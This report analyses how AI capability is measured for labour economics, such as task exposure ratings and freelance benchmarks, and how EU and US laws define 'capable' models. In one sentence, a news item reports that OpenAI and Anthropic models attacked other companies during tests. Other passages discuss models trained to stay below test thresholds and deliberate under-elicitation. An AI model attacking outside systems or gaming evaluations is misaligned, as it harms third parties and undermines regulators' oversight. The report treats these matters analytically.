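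People and GPT-4 gave similar averages but often disagreed about which tasks were exposed. They agreed on whether a task was E1 80.8 percent of the time. Two raters who each applied the label at random to about 15 percent of tasks would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. The ratings therefore support claims about the average task better than claims about a particular occupation. For example, mathematicians scored 100 percent on GPT-4's E1 ratings but weren't among the human raters' top five occupations, where the highest score was 76.5 percent, for interpreters and translators.

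These estimates date from 2023, and the boundary between E1 and E2 has moved since. The instructions gave summarising long documents and finding current facts on the internet as examples of E2. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that does online research, fills in forms and updates customer records. If an ordinary chatbot can now do 5 of the 8 E2 tasks in the example, the first score rises from 15 to 40 percent and the second from 35 to 47.5 percent. The third stays at 55 percent because it already counts E2 tasks as if the software had been built. It would rise only if models could now help with tasks that the raters had labelled E0.

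### What the raters took for granted

Raters could label a task E2 if they found it "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time it took. The software didn't have to exist, and nobody had to estimate what it would cost to build or whether anyone would buy it. The E1 + E2 score therefore assumes the use of software that somebody still had to build.

The imaginary worker is also assumed to have average expertise in their job. The labels depend on what access to the model *can* do for that worker, so they don't account for workers who ask it the wrong question. Members of the public who used medical chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. A nurse would probably do better than they did, but the labels don't measure how much better.

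Time spent checking the model's output is harder to classify. Strictly, it counts, because the work has to be of equal quality, but the instructions don't mention it and nobody measured it. Suppose a report normally takes an hour. With a model, the worker spends 20 minutes on a draft and 15 minutes checking it. That is a useful saving of 42 percent, but not enough for the task to be exposed under the rubric. A rater who forgot the checking would label it E1.

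Legal and organisational barriers mostly don't affect whether a task is rated as exposed. In one of the examples given to raters, prescribing allergy medication gets an E2 label even though a human still has to make the final decision. Negotiating contracts gets the same label, with a note that many people would have to agree to use the new tools. Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as a measure of technical potential and make no prediction about when companies will adopt the technology. They guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the raters' estimates, which is partly why they set the threshold as high as 50 percent.

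#### A test of the time saving

In a 2025 trial, METR directly measured how AI tools affected the time 16 experienced programmers took to complete tasks. The programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

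The rubric lists writing code as an example of E1 work. A task that takes an hour without the model qualifies as E1 only if it takes at most 30 minutes with it, but in this trial such a task would have taken about 71 minutes. This result is a reason for caution about any estimate that relies on people's impressions of how much time AI saves, including those of people who use it every day.

This result doesn't refute the exposure scores. The programmers were experts in their own projects, so they probably had less to gain than the average worker in the rubric, and they used tools from early 2025. METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested that AI saved time, but METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so kept some tasks out of the study. If they mostly withheld the tasks where AI helps them most, the follow-up understates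 the time saved.

Saving time on one task may save little time on the whole job. If a new feature takes ten hours to write and ten hours to review and test, halving the writing time reduces the total by only a quarter. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have to wait for others, and that their analysis largely fails if jobs don't break down into separate tasks.

### What people already use models for

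Another approach is to count the tasks people bring to a model in practice. Anthropic's Economic Index does this, starting with millions of anonymised conversations with Claude. The index matches conversations to O*NET tasks and sorts them by whether the user hands the task over (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). Microsoft researchers have built a similar score from conversations with Bing Copilot.

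In 2026, Anthropic combined its records of Claude use with the 2023 ratings in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it was rated E1 or E2 and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score also depends on how much of the working day each task takes, which the original scores left out.

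Suppose people in the 20-task occupation use Claude for 6 of the 11 feasible tasks, handing over 2 and doing the other 4 with its help. If the tasks take equally long, observed exposure is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/20, or 20 percent.

The two kinds of measure give very different results. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of tasks had theoretical potential, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure score of any occupation, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers had a score of zero. Anthropic suggests several reasons why use falls short of potential, including the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to verify the results. For example, Anthropic had never seen Claude authorise drug refills and send prescription information to pharmacies, although that task has an E1 label.

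The 33 percent must understate the share of computing tasks for which people use AI, because it leaves out ChatGPT and every other company's models and counts augmentation at half weight. It also doesn't measure how good the work was or how long it took. People may use a model for tasks where it doesn't help, as METR's programmers did, or overlook tasks where it would.

The new measure also keeps mistakes from the old one, because it can't count a task as covered if the 2023 raters labelled it E0. This doesn't seem to matter much so far, since such tasks made up only 3 percent of Claude's recorded use.

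Anthropic found that its measure of observed exposure was slightly related to the US government's job forecasts. For every 10 points of exposure, an occupation's forecast growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical scores showed no such relationship. This is only mild evidence that recorded use is the better guide to the next few years because, as Anthropic notes, the government's past forecasts did little better than extending existing trends.

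### Grading finished work

Labels and usage records don't show whether a model's work is good enough, so someone has to evaluate the work itself. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. Its results therefore rely on these workers' judgement rather than on what raters imagine a model could do. The study found that AI tends to improve broadly and continuously across tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. It included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so its success rates don't measure the share of all work that AI can do.

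OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models' work with that of professionals in the same field. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that human graders preferred the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47 percent of comparisons. The conditions favoured the model because the tasks were self-contained, needed little knowledge of a particular workplace, and came with detailed instructions that somebody in most offices would first have to write.

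Newer scores on GDPval tasks compare models with each other rather than with human professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points on an Elo scale, the kind of rating used in chess. The scale is set so that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 1600 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82 percent of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. This isn't an update of the 47 percent, because it doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a human professional. OpenAI didn't report a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, although its launch tables include several other tests of professional work.

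#### Whole freelance projects

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test that uses larger pieces of work, 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The model works alone from the client's brief and files. A model's automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its result at least as good as the professional's.

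When the index came out in 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent.

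Some of this increase comes from better elicitation rather than better models. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These conditions were sensible for the Center for AI Safety's purpose, which was to find out what the models could realistically achieve, but the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is a poor estimate of how much the models alone improved.

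Cost also matters to a client. If 15.8 percent of attempts succeed and an acceptable project is worth $600, an attempt is worth about $95 on average. A client who spent the full $150 budget on each attempt would lose money, even before paying someone to check which attempts worked. Many attempts cost less than the full budget, though, so the average cost could be below $95.

It is also hard to tell which attempts worked. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On the newer models, it accepted far too much work, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's attempts instead of 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's instead of 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. The judge would have had to inspect the 3D file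 to detect this. The judge still ranked the models well, so it may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know which model is better.

GDPval's 47 percent and the Remote Labor Index's original 2.5 percent come from about the same period and are compatible because they measure success on different kinds of work. GDPval uses well-specified tasks, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, many of which need skilled use of graphical software. Even the freelance projects leave out much of what employees do. They start from a brief, for example, but an employee may spend weeks working out with colleagues what the brief should be. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

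### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks should a software company build AI tools for? | E2 labels | Cost, demand and whether the tool would work |
| Where should an employer offer training in AI this year? | Recorded use in similar occupations | Quality, and use of other companies' models |
| Can staff use a model for first drafts? | Expert-graded tasks such as GDPval, plus a trial that times the checking | The work of writing clear instructions |
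| Can a client give a whole project to a model? | Remote Labor Index results for that kind of project | Projects that need long contact with the client |
| Which occupations should a labour economist watch? | Rankings by exposure or recorded use | Whether AI will raise or lower employment |

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately made no distinction between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them, so "exposed" in the last row does not mean "at risk", although readers often take it that way. If translators can work twice as fast, their customers might hire half as many or order twice as many translations. An exposure score doesn't include how demand responds to lower prices or how the software and its users will change, and a forecaster would need to know both.

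### Using exposure to explain employment

Economists can also compare exposure scores with changes in employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 version of the E1 + 0.5 E2 score and followed employment in each group until June 2026.

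They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But for workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but weren't dismissing more of them.

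The study depends much less on the accuracy of the scores than the headline figures do, because the scores only have to put occupations in roughly the right order. If the raters had been twice as optimistic about software as they should have been for every occupation, the five groups would be the same.

The 19 percent is a gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have joined the first group join the second instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. The first group is then 18 percent smaller than the second, although just as many young people have jobs. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones.

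#### Is AI the cause?

A high exposure score measures what AI could do, so by itself it can't show that an employer used AI. Exposed occupations also differ in other ways, such as employing more graduates. In the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation. In the study's main regression, young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. Controlling for the share of graduates halved the difference to about 9 points, which was only marginally significant.

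If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, education is part of how AI has its effect, and controlling for education removes part of that effect from the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

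Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and began to lose ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were about back to their earlier position relative to other occupations. A return to normal explains the decline up to that point, but not the further fall of 17 or 18 points that followed.

Repeating the analysis with five other exposure measures, including the one from Bing Copilot, gave similar results. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because measures that all rate office work highly will share the same confounding factors. The split between automation and augmentation in Claude's usage records is a better test. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both in the same analysis, along with overall usage, only automation was associated with a significant decline in young people's employment, of about 10 percent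 for each standard deviation. Worse education or higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the usage data come from 2025 and later, so in some occupations companies may have cut junior hiring before they turned to AI.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group of young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP data but by about 2 points in a national census survey, a difference that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources showed similar gaps of 23 and 21 points.

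Anthropic used national survey data and its own measure of observed exposure, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. It did find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, though this result was barely statistically significant. Both findings can be true because a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer may take a job in another field or go back to university, and the statistics would not then count them as an unemployed programmer. For a government deciding whether to help young people into work, the hiring figures matter more than the unemployment rate, and it could reasonably act on them before it is known how much of the decline is due to AI.

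## Which conditions do legal definitions of capability leave open?

When a law applies to models "capable" of something, who has legal duties depends on which models count as capable. If the law doesn't state the conditions for judging this, companies, regulators and judges have to supply them, and they may disagree about whether the law covers a model even when they agree on every test result.

### "Capable" in the EU AI Act

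Two capability terms in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act help determine the duties of a model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Its provider has to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

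The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51, a model with these capabilities counts as one "with systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

"Competently" implies some standard of success, but the Act gives no number. Neither definition specifies which tools the model may use, how much fine-tuning it may have had or who is using it. The first definition does settle one condition. It applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company can't avoid it by offering a chat window instead of the weights.

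The word "recorded" implies that somebody has measured the best models, but the Act doesn't specify how. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. If Astra were the most advanced model, a rival that scored 80 percent would exceed the record set in the first harness but not the one set in the second.

Under Article 51, evaluations should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can add benchmarks through secondary legislation. If it named a benchmark with a harness and a number of attempts, it would settle several conditions at once.

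The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk by weighing the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used for training. They also include evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones and which tools it can access. The Act therefore treats tools and further training as factors to weigh, but doesn't specify how much of either to assume.

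The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to make the first definition easier to apply. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it chose a rule of thumb under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

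Actual capability still overrides the rule of thumb. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech competently. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can qualify if it is exceptionally capable.

The guidelines also partly answer the question about fine-tuning. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider's own fine-tuned versions count as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets this to mean that a smaller variant is still general-purpose if the larger model it came from was. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

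### How a provider can contest the classification

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can then submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model doesn't present systemic risks.

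According to the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. To rebut the presumption, the provider has to submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the tools it expects the model to use and how much text the model can take in at once. Both are conditions behind a capability claim, but the guidelines don't specify how much elicitation should go into producing the benchmark results.

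The rules are clearer about safeguards. A provider can't escape classification by arguing that safeguards such as filters make a highly capable model safe. But it could still present a low score caused by refusals as a lack of capability, unless the Commission asked for results from a helpful-only version of the model.

The Commission also doesn't regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, so an unchanged model could have high-impact capabilities in 2025 and lack them in 2027. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider has to notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Better tools for an unchanged model could reasonably count as such a change, though the guidelines don't say so.

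### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, specified two of these conditions. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous uses.

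The order also named a type of user, since one of its examples was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. But it didn't define "easily", which could refer to the money, time or skill a modification requires. A modification that takes a specialist one afternoon is quick, but it isn't easy for most people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had to decide what "easily" meant.

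California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model partly as one that is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". "Adaptable" allows for some modification, which the EU's "capable" leaves unclear. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, and no capability test is involved.

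Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how they decide whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The law leaves developers to decide who a model must be able to assist, and how often it must succeed, to count as having such a capability.

SB 53 is more precise about what to compare the model with. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because other companies' models give the same answers. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on a comparison with other companies' models.

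| Definition | Tools | Fine-tuning | Success rate | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Not stated | Not stated | "Competently" | Not stated |
| EU: high-impact capabilities | Not stated | Not stated | As high as the most advanced models | Not stated |
| Order 14110: dual-use foundation model | Not stated | Whatever counts as "easily modified" | "High levels of performance" | Non-experts, in the weapons example |
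| California: frontier model | Not relevant | Adds to the computation total | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its testing duties covered more conditions. Large developers would have had to describe how they test whether a model could be misused, modified, run with more computing power or combined with other software in ways that increase the risk of severe harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

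Listing conditions in the testing duties instead of the definition lets companies tell from a single number whether the law covers them. Those it covers still have to consider what other people could do with their models. Readers of other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, can start by checking whether a capability term decides who is covered or only what covered developers must do.

### One model, three readings

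Suppose a law covers any model "capable of carrying out cyberattacks on company networks", and the regulator counts a model as capable if it succeeds in at least 30 percent of a set of simulated attacks. A developer plans to publish the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are invented.

| Reading of "capable" | Conditions | Success rate | Covered at 30%? | Covered at 50%? |
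|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | Published version, with its refusals and standard tools | 4% | No | No |
| As reasonably modified | $2,000 of fine-tuning and a free harness | 35% | Yes | No |
| As maximally elicited | $3 million of further training, a specialist harness and 100 attempts | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The developer could defend the first reading by arguing that it can test the version it supplies in advance and has no control over what strangers do with it later. This reading suits laws that protect ordinary customers, such as the advertising rules. But under a law against misuse, it would let the developer publish a model that anyone with $2,000 could turn into an effective attack tool.

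The third reading closes that gap but doesn't limit how much further training counts. With enough of it, almost any model could pass the test, so the law would eventually cover nearly every model instead of only the dangerous ones. The developer would also be held responsible for skills that someone else spent $3 million adding.

The second reading fits best when the weights are public, because it counts the changes people are likely to make. Somebody still has to decide which modifications are reasonable, and the answer will change as fine-tuning gets cheaper. If the developer only hosted the model and didn't allow fine-tuning, the reasonable modifications would be limited to better prompts, jailbreaks and outside tools.

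Whether the definition covers the model also depends on the required success rate. If the regulator required 50 percent instead of 30, only the third reading would cover it. A law that specified the permitted modifications but not the success rate would leave the case undecided.

#### The same model under real laws

The model would fit the central wording of Executive Order 14110 under the second reading, if $2,000 of fine-tuning counts as easy and 35 percent counts as a high level of performance. But its developer probably wouldn't have had to report it. Until the government set more detailed criteria, the order's reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's law wouldn't cover the model either, regardless of its capabilities.

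The EU would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, because its training compute of 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations is above the 10^25 threshold. The developer could reply that the model's score of 4 percent is far below the scores of the most advanced models. To judge that argument, the Commission would have to choose one of the three readings and apply it to the other models too. It would be unfair to the developer to compare this model's 60 percent after $3 million of work with a rival model's score as supplied.

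Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider responsible for the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

If the $2,000 of fine-tuning used 10^21 operations, it was 10,000 times below the suggested threshold of 10^25 (a third of 3 × 10^25), although it raised the success rate from 4 to 35 percent. It might still count under the general principle, because it significantly changed what the model can do. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

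The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of many smaller ones, which supports the second reading. But this is only an inference, because the guidelines make the argument when discussing responsibility, not the meaning of "capable".

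### How the Code of Practice fills part of the gap

The EU's Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part for models with systemic risk, contains the most detailed elicitation rule in these European and American texts. Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art", for example by adjusting inference compute, harnesses, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. They must also do at least two further things:

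- match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios
- match the context in which they expect people to use the model, such as its harness and tools

The first requirement concerns attackers and the second concerns ordinary products, but a model could be dangerous in either setting. For example, an attacker might have to fine-tune a model to get malware from it, while a company's customers might give it access to email and bank accounts without meaning any harm.

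The expected context includes products that the signatory is planning or considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar uses of its own model. Testing a model only as a chatbot would therefore be insufficient if people already use similar models as independent coding agents and the signatory can't rule out that use.

For the hypothetical model, the Code requires at least the second reading if one of the developer's scenarios involves a criminal with $2,000 and the published weights. If another scenario involves a group with $3 million, the testing has to go further. But each signatory writes its own scenarios, and the Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate".

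The Code describes people who might steal a model in much more detail than people who might misuse one. It defines one group of potential thieves as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no inside access. The Code gives no such profile of people who might use a model to build a weapon, although it could have described them in the same way.

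The Code sets some minimum standards for testing. Evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires a separate safety margin for uncertainties, including possible under-elicitation.

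The biggest limitation is that this part of the Code covers testing only for models the Act has already classified as having systemic risk, so it gives no method for testing whether that classification is right. The Commission could reasonably ask for evidence that meets Appendix 3.2 when a provider contests the presumption, but neither the Act nor the guidelines require this.

### What force the Code has

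Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The Commission will focus its enforcement for companies that sign and follow the Code on checking that they keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that don't sign must show how they comply in another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access.

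A signatory of the Code that follows Appendix 3.2 has a good argument that it tested properly, but no guarantee that the Commission will agree. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist. Unlike the Code, these formal technical standards would create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company that follows them complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the Code's force when it says the Code offers this presumption.

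### What the AI Office has done

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

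The Commission's AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

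The Commission didn't initially name any recipients. The Swiss financial news site cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, after both had admitted their models attacked other companies during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

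None of these steps defines "capable". But developers' answers to the questions about independent evaluations could show the AI Office how much elicitation they do. If the Office isn't satisfied with the answers, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. It would then have to choose the tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts, and other developers would probably treat those choices as a guide to what the Act requires.

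### Why lawmakers might leave conditions open

Laws usually last longer than testing methods. A legislature that had listed the best elicitation techniques in 2023 would probably have left out compaction and groups of cooperating agents. The comparison with "the most advanced models" avoids this problem because its standard rises as models improve.

Open wording also gives regulators discretion over unusual cases and makes evasion harder. If a law specified one harness and ten attempts, a developer could train its model to stay just below the threshold in that harness. If the law uses a general term like "capable", the regulator can test the model another way.

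The disadvantage is that developers can be unsure what the law requires. Two honest developers with identical models could read it differently, so that one pays for months of safety work and the other does nothing. A small company may also struggle to decide whether to hire lawyers and testers before it has sold anything.

A definition that leaves test conditions open can also reward developers for deliberately under-eliciting a model's capabilities. The developer of the hypothetical model could discover, by spending only $2,000 on fine-tuning, that the model can succeed in 35 percent of attacks, but that discovery would bring expensive duties. If the developer never tries fine-tuning, it can honestly report 4 percent.

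Suppose the duties cost €5 million, and a developer caught avoiding them pays a €15 million fine plus the original €5 million. If the chance of getting caught is p, not testing costs €20 million × p on average, while testing costs €5 million. A developer that cares only about money will test when p is above 25 percent. A regulator can encourage more testing by raising the fine, testing more models itself or making the developer prove that its elicitation was thorough.

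The EU limits this incentive for the largest models. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Commission regardless of its test results, and must prove that the model is an exception if it wants an exemption. The incentive remains for providers of models below that threshold, and for those above it that hope to get an exemption with low scores.

A statute could be more specific than a bare "capable" without setting out a detailed test protocol. It could say which users matter, whether modifications count and what kind of success rate is relevant, and leave the figures to guidance that a regulator updates every year. The wording "after any modification that a skilled individual could make for less than an amount set by the regulator" would last about as long as "capable" and be much less open to dispute. The regulator would still need the staff to keep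 its figures up to date.

### Computation as a substitute for capability

Thresholds for training compute avoid most of these questions. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and the amount doesn't depend on who tests the model or how well they elicit its capabilities.

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A developer with better data or methods can get more capability from the same number of operations. Training compute also leaves out inference compute, so a model that becomes much more capable when users pay for longer runs stays in the same legal category.

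The computation total itself depends on counting rules. If a developer generates 100 pieces of training text with a model and keeps the best 10, the guidelines include the computation for all 100, unless the public can access the text. Two models trained on identical text could therefore have different legal totals, depending on whether the text was public. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used as many as 11.7 × 10^24, which is above the threshold.

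Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, creates a larger gap. The guidelines don't count the computation used to train the stronger model, so the new model can gain some of the stronger model's skills while staying below 10^25. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2025 with a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

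A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as training gets cheaper. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it quicker to contest, or exploring thresholds based on other factors, including capability.

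Training compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to test carefully. The EU's system allows for this, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. But both processes depend on a judgement about capability, so the Commission still has to specify which tools, modifications, users and success rates it will assume.

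## What should an evaluation report state about its conditions?

Once a regulator has decided which tools, modifications and users to assume, it needs results from tests that match those assumptions, and it can identify them only if the testers recorded their conditions. The same is true of a buyer or researcher who relies on someone else's figure. But testers often leave conditions out, even in papers whose purpose is to measure what a model can do.

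### What academic papers leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidate records, of which 18,574 met their criteria. They then used a language model to read all the abstracts, along with the full text of the 4,766 papers that had it available.

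Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Without a date, "we tested ChatGPT" could refer to any of several models. Of the full texts on models capable of extended reasoning, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was on. Far more papers, 71.9 percent, described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6 percent of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2 percent, disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

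Small losses from several settings can add up. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine settings each reduce a model's performance to 95 percent of its potential. If the effects are independent, the model performs at 0.95^9, or 63 percent, of its potential. Real settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another, so a reader can't correct a score this way without knowing the settings.

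Readers who see only the abstract often learn even less. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not find out that the study used one small model without web search.

A study of many leading models could justify a general conclusion, but the audit didn't separate such studies from ones that generalise from a single weak model. The estimate also relies on 231 papers that two people labelled to correct the language model's errors. It would be 50.2 percent if only one person's labels were used as the standard, and 58.6 percent if only the other's were.

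The disclosure figures also come from an uneven sample. Full text was available for about a quarter of the papers, and half of those were medical. Reporting may be better in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier review of 159 medical studies in such journals. Of those studies, 50.9 percent gave the date, but only 6.3 percent reported whether the model had web access.

#### How far behind were the models?

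In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap between the models researchers tested and the best ones available at the time. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

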